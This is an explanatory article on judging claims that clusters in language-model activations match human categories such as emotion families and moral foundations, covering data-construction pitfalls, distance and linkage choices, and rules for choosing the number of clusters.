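# Judging claims that clusters in AI model activations match human categories

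## What it means to say that clusters recover a human taxonomy

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of unlabeled numbers called activations. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers can run a clustering algorithm, which groups similar lists together, and compare the groups with a human taxonomy, a category system that people have already made, such as the families into which psychologists sort emotions. If the two look alike, researchers often say that the clusters "recover" the taxonomy.

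Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a typical claim of this kind in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They sorted 171 emotion words into ten clusters and found groupings that "align well with intuitive taxonomies of emotion concepts". This could mean only that joy lies nearer to excitement than to grief, which few people would dispute, or, more strongly, that the model has families of emotion and uses them.

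### From texts to named groups

The steps behind such claims are easier to follow in a smaller study. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether small open models arrange moral concepts the way a well-known psychological theory does.

The analyst first chooses the items to cluster. Here they were six moral concepts: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concept had 40 sentences about it, and each sentence had a neutral counterpart of similar length and topic.

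A model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones, called activations. One of the models, OLMo-2 1B, has 16 layers and computes 2,048 numbers per token at each. Reblitz-Richardson averaged these over the tokens in each sentence, which gave one vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, per sentence at each layer. A vector is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, where distances and angles work as they do on paper.

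A sentence's vector reflects everything about the sentence, including its grammar and length, so analysts usually compute one vector per concept. The
common method produces a concept vector by averaging the vectors of texts about the concept and subtracting a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson mainly used a different method, training a linear probe (a simple classifier) to find the flat boundary that best separates the moral sentences from their neutral partners. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represented the concept. The two methods gave related but different directions.

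The analyst then looks for structure among the items. Hierarchical clustering starts with each item in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats this until one group remains, which yields a tree. The analyst has to define "close" for both single items and groups; the rule for groups is called the linkage. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Both methods can produce a partition, a division of the items into groups that do not overlap. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, without assigning items to groups. Analysts often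 plot the first two of these principal components and look for patterns.

Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and that loyalty, authority and sanctity form another. No layer produced this split. At the seventh layer, for example, the clustering tree joined loyalty to authority and then added liberty, which the theory places in the other group. The trees paired care with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers.

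Finally, the analyst names the resulting clusters. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that care and sanctity both concern protection, of persons from harm and of sacred things from degradation. That is plausible, but so would "attachment to others" have been if care had paired with loyalty.

### The human schemes

One tradition in psychology, made famous by Paul Ekman's work, sorts emotions into a few basic families: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Each family includes more specific emotions, so nervousness falls under fear. Another tradition, which goes back to James Russell's 1980 work, places emotions on two continuous axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Emotion words plotted on these axes roughly form a circle, with excitement in the pleasant, intense part and boredom nearly opposite.

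Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed from 2004 onwards, holds that moral judgment draws on several innate concerns. The study above uses the theory's usual list of six, which includes liberty, a later addition. The theory divides them into individualizing concerns, which protect individuals, and binding concerns, which hold communities together. One competing theory, morality-as-cooperation, derives seven moral domains from evolutionary game theory.

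For everyday things, the usual standard is WordNet, a database of English in which lexicographers grouped synonyms and linked the groups by "is a kind of". For example, a dog is a kind of canine, a canine is a kind of carnivore, and a carnivore is a kind of mammal. Researchers use these chains to test whether a model places dogs nearer to wolves than to sparrows, and whether it separates animals from tools.

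These schemes differ in structure, which affects what could count as a match. Families of emotion form a partition and WordNet is a tree, but the valence-arousal circle has no groups. If a model's emotion vectors lay evenly around such a circle, any borders between clusters would be arbitrary. Whether these schemes describe people well is a separate dispute.

### Five claims of rising strength

"The clusters recover the taxonomy" can stand for any of these:

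1. Similarities among items in the model correlate with the similarities people see.
2. A partition of the activations agrees with the taxonomy better than chance.
3. The activations form discrete groups and not a continuum.
4. This taxonomy fits the activations better than its rivals do.
5. The model uses the categories in its computation.

Saying that clusters recover a human taxonomy can mean that the model's similarities between items correlate with human ones. To test this, a researcher computes the model's similarity for every pair of items, collects human judgments for the same pairs, and correlates the two, a method called representational similarity analysis. With 171 emotion words there are 14,535 pairs, but they are far from independent because each word appears in 170 of them. A significance test therefore has to shuffle the words rather than the pairs. Even a perfect correlation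 would not show that the items form groups, since people and a model could agree exactly on how similar the hues of a colour wheel are, and the wheel has no gaps.

Showing that clusters match human categories better than chance requires an agreement score, which measures how well two partitions match, and a null baseline, which is the score the same analysis gives when the match is absent by construction. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) shows how modest a real agreement can be. The paper clusters the activations of seven models on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral", with the number of clusters set to 28. It measures agreement by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 at chance level and 1 for identical partitions. The best layers reached 0.17 to 0.21. Yet comments with different labels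 from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families, and random reshuffling of the families almost never produced so large a difference (p = 0.0001). The clusters therefore agree with the human labels above chance, but "recovers" would be a strong word for this level of agreement.

When a test has too few items, even a perfect match may not be statistically significant. Six moral concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the individualizing and binding groups perfectly one time in ten. Reblitz-Richardson points out that no result could therefore have reached the usual 5% level, and that the failure to find the split is weak evidence against it.

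To show that activations form discrete groups, a researcher needs more than a k-means result, because k-means returns k groups from any data, including a featureless cloud. The researcher has to show that items lie much closer to their own group than to the next one, and that a single cloud would not look the same. The silhouette score measures the first of these on a scale from −1 to 1. In all seven models that Iyer and colleagues studied, the score was highest at k = 2, and the two groups largely separated positive from negative emotions. But the score is undefined for k = 1, and one long cloud cut in the middle could also produce a peak at k = 2.

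The number of clusters found can depend on the method used, as a dispute about model-written text shows. An earlier paper plotted answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" on two principal components and reported two primary clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with new answers and found that two components explained only 25 to 41% of the variance. They then ran three clustering methods on 2,150 answers that the earlier team had shared, and got 4 groups from one, 5 from another, and 42 or more from the third. The data were embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a finished text) rather than activations, but clustering works the same way on both.

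Saying that clusters recover a taxonomy implies that they match it better than they match rival taxonomies. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) argues that the objects in a dataset usually divide into real categories in many ways, and that the data alone cannot determine which of them count. The emotion data support this. Iyer and colleagues compared the same activations with three label schemes, and agreement came within 5% of its maximum at 2 to 4 clusters for four sentiment classes, 3 to 6 for seven emotion families, and 13 to 17 for all 28 labels. A researcher who tested only one of these schemes would have found some support for it. Comparing the raw scores doesn't show which scheme fits best, because adjusted mutual information (AMI) depends on how many categories a scheme has and how large they are.

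A study can favour one taxonomy only if it puts rival taxonomies through the same procedure and makes the scores comparable. Some of the rivals should be mundane, such as grouping by writing style. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the six moral directions together with fifteen directions for moral dilemmas, the two sets separated cleanly, probably because the texts behind them differed in style, with plain statements in the first set and short stories in the second.

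Finding clusters that match a human taxonomy does not show that the model uses that taxonomy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that later steps of the computation use. It recommends removing or altering the information to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. It also cautions that an effect shows that a component matters but not what it does, partly because other components can compensate for the damage. If adding a "fear" vector to the activations makes a model's text more fearful, this is evidence that the model uses that direction, but not that it uses the family of emotions to which psychologists assign fear. Evidence that it uses the family would be that moving the activations across a family border changes behaviour more than moving them equally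 far within the family.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a later claim does not logically imply the earlier ones. A model could well use a direction such as valence, which would satisfy the last claim for one axis, while its activations form a continuum without distinct clusters.

### Decodable and clustered

A category is decodable if a classifier trained on labelled examples can identify it from the activations of new examples. People easily mistake this for clustering.

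A category can be decodable even when clustering does not recover it. Suppose 200 sentences are plotted as points, 100 about care in red and 100 about loyalty in blue. Each colour forms a tall, narrow cloud with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 5 vertically, and the vertical spread comes from something unrelated, such as sentence length. The centres are 2 apart horizontally, so the clouds overlap, but a vertical line halfway between them puts about 84% of the points on the correct side. Without the colours, the points form one tall cloud, with no dip in the middle to show where that line should go. K-means with k = 2 will split the cloud horizontally, into long sentences and short ones. Each half will contain about as many sentences about care as about loyalty, so the agreement between clusters and categories will be roughly zero.

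Clustering can find groups that still fail the usual check for separateness. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated overlapping groups. With two equal groups whose centres lay 3 standard deviations apart, k-means assigned over 80% of the members correctly, but the silhouette score reached the conventional threshold of 0.5 in only about a fifth of the runs with 80 or more observations. A low silhouette score therefore does not prove that categories are absent. Hennig makes the same point with a survey of attitudes, in which men and women are a real division of the respondents but their answers need not form two clusters, or differ at all.

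The same gap between probes and clusters appears in language models. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, every moral concept had a probe that reached 100% accuracy at some layer, while label-free clustering of the moral sentences in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, never exceeded an AMI of 0.032. These results somewhat overstate the gap, because each probe only had to distinguish its own concept from neutral text, while the clusters had to separate six concepts from one another. The test sets were also small. Iyer and colleagues tested both methods on the same 28 labels and found a milder version of the pattern, in which linear probes could still predict much of the fine detail that the clusters blurred.

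### Interpretive bias

Interpretive bias here means reading an expected scheme into output that could be interpreted in other ways. For example, ten clusters of emotion words might look like Ekman's families with a few extras, regions of the valence-arousal circle, or groups of words that appear in the same kinds of story. An analyst who has one of these schemes in mind will tend to see it and treat the words that don't fit as exceptions.

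The term "interpretive bias" comes from medicine. Kaptchuk (2003), in *Effect of interpretive bias on research evidence*, describes several such biases and argues that they can occur in even the most rigorous work and become obvious only in retrospect. In one experiment he cites, 297 science graduate students rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with beliefs the experimenter had led the students to hold.

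Interpretive bias differs from fraud in that a fraudulent analyst knows the reported result is false, while interpretive bias needs no invented data and usually no intent. It also differs from statistical noise, which shrinks with more data, whereas more data will not decide between two readings that both fit. Noise and interpretive bias can occur together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that common methods yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Its title comes from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In such cases, the analyst reads meaning into a pattern produced by noise. Anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting non-human things with human minds, overlaps only partly with interpretive bias. Someone who finds WordNet's mammals in a set of clusters may be over-reading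 them without crediting the model with feelings or thoughts.

Published work may also favour matches. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers commonly judge even unsupervised methods, which use no labels, by whether people can give the resulting structures coherent names. Groups that nobody can name are then less likely to count as findings. The paper also grants that a model trained mostly on human writing should share many human categories, so an analyst has good reason to expect a match.

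Expectations can also affect results earlier, while the data are being collected. Kaptchuk calls this orientation bias. In his example, psychology students believed that some of their rats had been bred for skill in mazes. Those rats did better, although all the rats were ordinary laboratory animals that the experimenters had assigned at random.

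## How categories enter the data before clustering begins

Clustering is unsupervised, but researchers often use labels to make the vectors that go into it, and the human categories can then shape the clusters without anyone intending it. Sofroniew and colleagues published their word list and prompts, so their emotion study shows step by step how this can happen:

1. They listed 171 emotion words.
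2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under study, write 1,200 short stories for each word, twelve on each of 100 topics.
3. They ran the same model over the stories and averaged the activations within each story, from the 50th token on.
4. They averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion.
5. They subtracted the mean over all emotions.
6. They removed the directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary most.
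7. They took the vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The labels determine which stories are written and which are averaged together. When k-means starts, each point represents one emotion word, so the clustering can no longer show that the stories about jealousy fall into two unrelated kinds, or that individual stories form no groups at all. It can still show which words lie close together. The prompts named single emotions rather than families such as joy or anger, so the clusters won't necessarily match those families, but several of the steps make a match more likely.

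### The list of items

An analyst can create a cluster by listing many words for one thing. The list above includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and measured the cosine similarity between emotion vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. "Afraid" had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened". Almost any clustering method will group words this similar, and the result will look like a fear family. If the list had included ten synonyms for boredom and only "afraid" for fear, the same model would probably have shown a boredom family, and "afraid" would have joined some larger group.

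Leaving items out of a dataset creates gaps between the items that remain. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled by emotion. Four of the emotions are pleasant (joy, love, excitement, gratitude) and four are unpleasant (sadness, anger, fear, disgust), and the study used only comments with a single label. That selection was reasonable for a study of sentiment, but anyone who clustered the eight vectors and found two well-separated groups would learn little, because the selection had already removed most of the emotions and comments that might fall between them.

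The word list can also skew the overall result. In Hollowell's analysis, 93 of the 171 words fell on the unpleasant half of the main axis because the list contains more unpleasant words than pleasant ones, not because the model leans towards negative emotion. Hollowell compared the model's placements with human ratings, available for 161 of the words, and found that the model placed words no further to the unpleasant side than the ratings predicted.

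A short word list can also hide structure. With all 171 words, Gemma's second principal component correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.67. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 words, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and in two-thirds of the sets arousal no longer aligned with that component. Another team had used 27 emotions and reported that no single component captured arousal, so the two studies disagreed largely because their lists differed in length.

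A long, fixed list of words lets researchers compare models on the same items and stops them from picking words after seeing the results. To find out how much the list matters, researchers can keep only one word from each set of near-synonyms, add neutral and mixed states, and check whether the same groups appear again.

### Texts written to order

If a story about fear contains the word "fear", a cluster of fear stories may show only that the model detects the word. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares this to a depression screener that detects only patients who say "I am depressed". To avoid this problem, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides texts, modelled on clinical tests, that convey emotions without naming them. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms in their prompt, and asked for actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances instead.

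Banning the word does not remove the vocabulary that goes with it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Another model wrote 709 stories about twelve emotions under the same prompt. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each story, ignoring word order, and assigned held-out stories to the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Much of what separates the categories is therefore already in the choice of words, before any language model reads the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that a simple embedding model might show similar structure, and they treated their clusters as a sanity check. They also showed that their vectors respond when only the dose changes in a sentence about taking a painkiller,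 which word averages cannot easily explain.

Human categories can also enter the data when the model under study writes the texts. Claude was trained on a great deal of writing about emotions, presumably including psychology textbooks. When it writes 1,200 stories about nervousness, it draws on what it learned in training about how nervousness differs from anger and resembles fear. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the stories reflect "what the model views as being related to the emotion". If the clusters then match the textbook families, they may just reproduce the groups Claude would have given if asked to sort the words. The match would still tell us something about the model, but it would be less surprising than it seems.

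The argument for writing texts to order is that it controls for topic. Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so differences in topic cannot explain differences between emotions. Comments from the internet are not balanced in this way.

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this circularity. One is to have one model write the stories and take the activations from another. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulated legal testimony, had Claude Opus 4.5 write stories about 23 emotions and took the activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Hollowell likewise had Gemma read stories by Claude. This shows that the structure is not specific to one reading model, but the second model can still pick up whatever sorting Claude put into the stories.

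Changing which model writes the texts is a better test. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories and then read both sets. In all four combinations of writer and reader, valence's correlation with the first principal component reached at least 0.72 at the best layer. Arousal's correlation with the second component depended more on the writer. Whichever model read the stories, it peaked at 0.41 and 0.45 on those by Gemma, but at no more than 0.21 on those by Apertus. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues conclude that a set of texts independent of any model would be a stronger control.

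Hollowell ran a partial test of the vectors on existing documents. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell compared the cosine between their vectors with how strongly the two emotions rose and fell together across 723 documents, and found a correlation of 0.907. Part of this agreement is mathematically built in, because two vectors that point almost the same way will rise and fall together on any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would be identical. A more independent test would compute new vectors from human-written texts and compare their arrangement with that of the original vectors.

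### Averaging over each category

Averaging can make categories look far more separate than the individual texts are. Suppose the averages for two emotions lie 1 unit apart, and single stories about each emotion scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10. The two sets of stories would overlap almost completely, and someone who assigned each story to the nearer average would be right 52% of the time.

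If the stories are independent, averaging 1,200 of them divides the random scatter by the square root of 1,200, about 35, so the standard deviation falls from 10 to 0.29. The averages are still 1 unit apart, but that is now more than three standard deviations. A new average of 1,200 stories would fall nearer its own group's centre about 96% of the time. The individual stories overlap as much as before, but a plot of the averages doesn't show it.

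The number of texts therefore affects how crisp a plot looks. *Reading Between The Lines* used 125 stories per emotion, which would cut independent noise by a factor of about 11, and van der Ben and colleagues used nine, which would cut it by a factor of 3.

Stories by one model are not fully independent, and averaging keeps whatever they share. Sofroniew and colleagues print five sample stories for each of several emotions. A character wipes sweaty palms on jeans in two of the five stories about nervousness and in one of the five about desperation. Someone's jaw goes slack in two of the five about surprise. Plots and names cancel out in the averaging, but repeated details like these can make the vectors for two emotions more similar. Hollowell found something like this in Gemma, where sixteen vectors for kinds of fear, which Hollowell describes as "a single racing-heart detector", reached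 their highest values on largely the same passages.

Averaging is still the right tool for some questions. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents fear in general needs some way to suppress the details of individual texts, such as plots and names. But comparing category averages shows only how they lie relative to one another. To find out whether texts fall into groups, the researcher has to cluster individual texts. The previous section's modest agreement scores, for emotions in Reddit comments and for the moral sentences of Reblitz-Richardson, came from clustering individual texts.

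### Subtracting a mean

After averaging, the vectors for different emotions are very similar because they share whatever short English stories have in common. Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes this shared part and makes the differences visible. It also makes some of the cosines between emotion vectors negative.

Suppose k vectors have equal length L and sum to zero, as vectors do once their mean is gone. The squared length of their sum is then zero as well. It is made up of k terms of L², one for each vector with itself, and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs, which average L² times the mean cosine c:

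kL² + k(k − 1)L²c = 0, so c = −1/(k − 1).

For six vectors the mean cosine is −0.2. Even if the six original averages were all equally far apart, with no two of them opposites, subtracting their mean would give every pair a cosine of −0.2. With only two concepts the cosine is always −1, so subtracting the mean of "joy" and "contentment" from each makes them exact opposites.

Sofroniew and colleagues report negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness "as expected". Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated much of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and counted one check as passed because five pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, pushed the model's output in opposing directions. Both studies had already subtracted the mean. With 171 vectors the formula gives only −0.006, so the subtraction does not force any particular pair far below zero. But it moves the zero point,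 so a negative cosine means roughly "less alike than an average pair". A negative cosine between joy and sadness is informative, but it does not show that the model treats them as opposites.

The choice of what to subtract can reverse a conclusion. Barenholtz describes another team's work on a "pain direction" in language models. The direction's cosine with fear was 0.12 when the team subtracted a pool of control sentences that included some about fear, but 0.58 when they subtracted a common neutral baseline. A reader who saw only the lower figure could conclude that the models represent pain and fear separately. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines also depended on whether concepts shared one set of neutral texts or each had its own. Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, also changes the angles.

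Subtracting the same vector from every item leaves the straight-line distances between items unchanged, so it does not affect k-means when the algorithm uses those distances. It does affect any clustering based on cosines, so an analyst using cosines should repeat the analysis with more than one baseline and compare the cosine similarity of opposites with that of the average pair, not with zero.

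### Neutral components, tokens and layers

Removing "neutral" components is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion. The analyst runs the model on neutral texts, finds the principal components that explain half of the variance in its activations, and deletes those directions from the emotion vectors. The analyst must therefore decide which texts are neutral. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant that contained no feelings or pleasantries. These may not vary in the ways that fiction does, so storytelling patterns could remain in the emotion vectors. Khan and colleagues warn that the procedure may instead remove too much, because the deleted directions may carry some of the signal.

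In practice, this step seems to matter less than the others. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without it. In Hollowell's replication, the step raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.68 to 0.72 for valence and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal. Publishing results both with and without the step, as Hollowell did, resolves the concern.

Averaging over tokens applies the story's label to every sentence in it, even one that only describes a kitchen. Starting the average at the 50th token leaves out the opening, where the emotion may not yet be apparent. Sofroniew and colleagues checked that their vectors were most active on the emotional parts of the stories, which suggests that the other parts did not dominate the vectors.

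The choice of layer can decide the result. In Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the first principal component had almost no correlation with valence up to about layer 17, but a correlation above 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, on the stories written by Apertus, the correlation was high before the middle of the network and near zero at layer 18. An analyst who picks the layer where human categories show up best has used those categories as labels. Khan and colleagues chose their layers by how well emotion labels could be read from them, but tested the vectors on sentiment labels that had played no part in the choice. Reusing the same emotion labels to judge clusters would be circular. Hollowell avoided the problem by fixing the layer in advance at two-thirds depth and showing that the arrangement was almost identical across the eight layers around it.

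### Labels in human-written data

Using human-written texts means the model doesn't write the stimuli, but labels can still enter the data in other ways. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used GoEmotions comments and reported that two open models arrange emotions much as the valence-arousal model of emotion does. Their prompt listed the emotion categories and asked the model to choose one. They then kept only the comments that the model had classified correctly, about 19% for one model and 14% for the other, and only the emotions with at least 100 such comments. This left 20 and 16 of the 28 categories, respectively. The filter kept examples in which the model had evidently recognised the emotion, but it also discarded most of the comments that did not fit the human scheme.

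Their distance measure also used labels. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and took its accuracy as the distance between them. They report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, which needs no trained classifier. But changing the distance measure does not undo the filtering. Repeating the analysis with the misclassified comments included would show how much of the arrangement depends on that filtering.

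## Distance, linkage and the number of clusters

Once the vectors are fixed, the analyst must choose how to measure the distance between two items, how to measure the distance between two groups, and how many groups to form. Each choice can change the clusters, even with only six items.

### Distance between items

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2 and depends only on the directions of the vectors.

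Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which items are neighbours. If x = (1, 0), y = (3, 0) and z = (0, 1), then x is nearer to z (1.41) than to y (2) by Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, x and y are at distance 0 and z is at distance 1 from both. If the vectors for "annoyed" and "furious" pointed the same way but differed in length, cosine distance would put them together, while Euclidean distance might put "annoyed" with other mild emotions. Which is right depends on whether the analyst thinks intensity should affect the grouping.

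scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the user guide of a popular Python library, advises choosing the metric that maximises the distance between samples in different classes and minimises it within each class. That is sensible for someone who wants to sort new items into known classes. For someone testing whether the clusters match a human taxonomy, it would build the match into the distances.

If all vectors have length 1, the two distances are closely related, because

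‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2(1 − cosine).

They then rank all pairs of items in the same order, although the numbers differ.

### Distance between groups

Hierarchical clustering also needs a linkage. The table gives the four common ones for a group S with p items and a group T with q items.

| Linkage | Distance between S and T | Clusters it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Single | the smallest d(s, t) | chains of near neighbours, often one large group and some tiny ones |
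| Complete | the largest d(s, t) | compact groups of limited width |
| Average | the sum of d(s, t) over all pairs, divided by pq | a compromise between single and complete |
| Ward | pq/(p + q) × (distance between the group means)² | compact groups of similar size |

In *Clustering strategy and method selection*, Hennig (2015) writes that single linkage takes only separation between clusters into account, while complete linkage aims only to keep the largest distance within a cluster low. Hennig considers both too extreme for many applications.

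Ward's formula is based on the sum of squared errors (SSE), the total squared distance of items from their group's mean. *ELKI* (2019), the documentation of an open-source data analysis library, defines the Ward distance as the amount by which a merger raises this sum: SSE(S ∪ T) − SSE(S) − SSE(T). This increase equals the squared distance between the two group means multiplied by pq/(p + q), where p and q are the group sizes. That factor explains why the method favors groups of similar size. If two groups of ten have means 1 apart, merging them raises the SSE by 5, but merging a group of ten with a single item 1 away from its mean raises it by only 0.91. Ward's method therefore absorbs stray items early and delays merging large groups.

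### Six items, five partitions

Suppose six emotion words lie along one direction in activation space, at these invented positions:

A = 0 (grief), B = 2 (sadness), C = 4.1 (nostalgia), D = 6.3 (calm), E = 9 (joy), F = 10 (excitement).

All four linkages first merge E with F, which are 1 apart, and then A with B, which are 2 apart. After that, they differ. Single linkage uses the distance to a group's nearest member, so C is 2.1 from {A, B} and 2.2 from D, and it joins A and B. This leaves three clusters, {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. D joins {A, B, C} next, at 2.2, which leaves {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}.

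In complete linkage, C is 4.1 from {A, B}, because the farthest member counts, so C merges with D instead. Average linkage and Ward's method make the same merger. All three therefore give the pairs {A, B}, {C, D}, {E, F} at k = 3. To get down to two clusters, the middle pair has to join one of its neighbours:

| Linkage | {A, B} with {C, D} | {C, D} with {E, F} | Partition at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
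| Complete | 6.3 | 5.9 | {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.3 | {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} |
| Ward | 17.64 | 18.49 | {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} |

K-means, which searches for the k centres that minimise the SSE, gives yet another answer. At k = 2, the best partition is {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, with an SSE of 15.7, compared with 22.6 for Ward's partition. Ward's method is also designed to keep the SSE low, but it merged C with D at an earlier step and cannot undo that.

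The k-means algorithm may also miss the clustering with the lowest SSE, depending on where the centres start. With k = 3 and starting centres at A, C and E, it finds the three pairs, whose SSE is 4.9. With starting centres at B, D and F, it stops at {A, B, C}, {D}, {E, F}, whose SSE is 8.9. It stops there because every item is already closest to the centre of its own group. C, for example, is 2.07 from its own centre and 2.2 from D. Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues note in *A white paper on good research practices in benchmarking* (2023) that different runs of the same algorithm often lead to different clusterings. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest SSE. scikit-learn can also choose starting centres that are far apart.

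The six items have now produced five partitions, and each of them is easy to name:

| Partition | Method | Possible names |
|---|---|---|
| grief, sadness, nostalgia, calm / joy, excitement | single, average, Ward (k = 2) | subdued and exuberant feelings |
| grief, sadness / nostalgia, calm, joy, excitement | complete (k = 2) | painful and agreeable feelings |
| grief, sadness, nostalgia / calm, joy, excitement | k-means (k = 2) | loss and well-being |
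| grief, sadness / nostalgia, calm / joy, excitement | complete, average, Ward, best k-means (k = 3) | sorrow, reflection and elation |
| grief, sadness, nostalgia / calm / joy, excitement | single, k-means from a poor start (k = 3) | negative, neutral and positive |

An analyst who ran only one of these methods would have found a sensible-looking scheme and had no sign that the other methods produced different ones. The schemes would also have different agreement scores when compared with a human scheme.

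The positions were chosen to produce near-ties. If the three pairs had been 20 apart, all four linkages would have found them at k = 3. Disagreement between methods is therefore a warning that the groups are not well separated. Agreement between similar methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Hennig points out that getting similar clusters from Ward's method and k-means is little evidence of the clusters' quality, because both methods favour the same kind of cluster.

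### Ward's method and cosine distance

Ward's method assumes squared Euclidean distances. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (Murtagh and Legendre, 2011) compares two common implementations, one that requires squared distances as input and one that squares the distances itself. The two give identical results when used correctly, but the first can produce a very different tree if the user supplies unsquared distances.

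Analysts often prefer cosine distance for activations, and for vectors of length 1 it equals half the squared Euclidean distance. A program that takes squared distances as input will therefore handle it correctly. But the formula in the documentation of SciPy's *linkage*, a widely used Python function, squares its input, so with cosine distances it would use the fourth power of the Euclidean distance and give far more weight to the most distant pairs.

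If the distances between the six items are squared once too often, Ward's method still finds the three pairs, but then merges {C, D} with {E, F} rather than with {A, B}. Its partition at k = 2 changes from "subdued and exuberant" to "painful and agreeable".

According to SciPy's documentation, Ward's method is correct only for Euclidean distances, and users who supply precomputed distances must check that they are Euclidean. scikit-learn accepts only the Euclidean metric for Ward's method. An analyst who wants to ignore vector length can scale every vector to length 1, then pass in the scaled vectors rather than precomputed distances and use the Euclidean metric.

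### Rules for choosing k

The elbow method plots the SSE against k and looks for the point where the curve stops falling steeply. Splitting a mixed group should lower the SSE much more than splitting a genuine cluster. For the six items, the lowest possible SSEs for k = 1 to 5 are 77.2, 15.7, 4.9, 2.5 and 0.5, so most people would see an elbow at 2 or 3. But six evenly spaced items at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have no groups, and their SSEs of 70, 16, 6, 4 and 2 give nearly the same curve.

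Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, also found, on larger simulated datasets, that elbow plots looked alike for three well-separated clusters, evenly scattered points and a single bell-shaped cloud. The apparent elbow also depends on how the axes are scaled and how many values of k are plotted. Schubert suggests that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from the elbow.

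For each item, the silhouette score compares a, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), or 0 if it is alone in its cluster, and the analyst picks the number of clusters, k, with the highest average score. This favours compact, well-separated clusters.

The silhouette rule inherits the choice of clustering method, because it scores whatever partitions it receives. For the six items, the average scores are:

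| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.518 | 0.351 | 2 |
| Complete | 0.463 | 0.520 | 3 |
| Average, Ward | 0.518 | 0.520 | 3 |
| K-means (best result) | 0.549 | 0.520 | 2 |

The scores for larger k are all lower. For Ward's method, a difference of 0.002 decides between two clusters and three.

*Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) proposed the gap statistic, which compares the real data with random data that have no clusters. The analyst generates many random datasets, usually by scattering points evenly over the range of the real data, and clusters each one. The gap at k is the average log SSE of the random datasets minus the log SSE of the real one. The analyst then picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap at k + 1 minus an allowance for random error. Unlike the silhouette rule, this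 rule can return k = 1.

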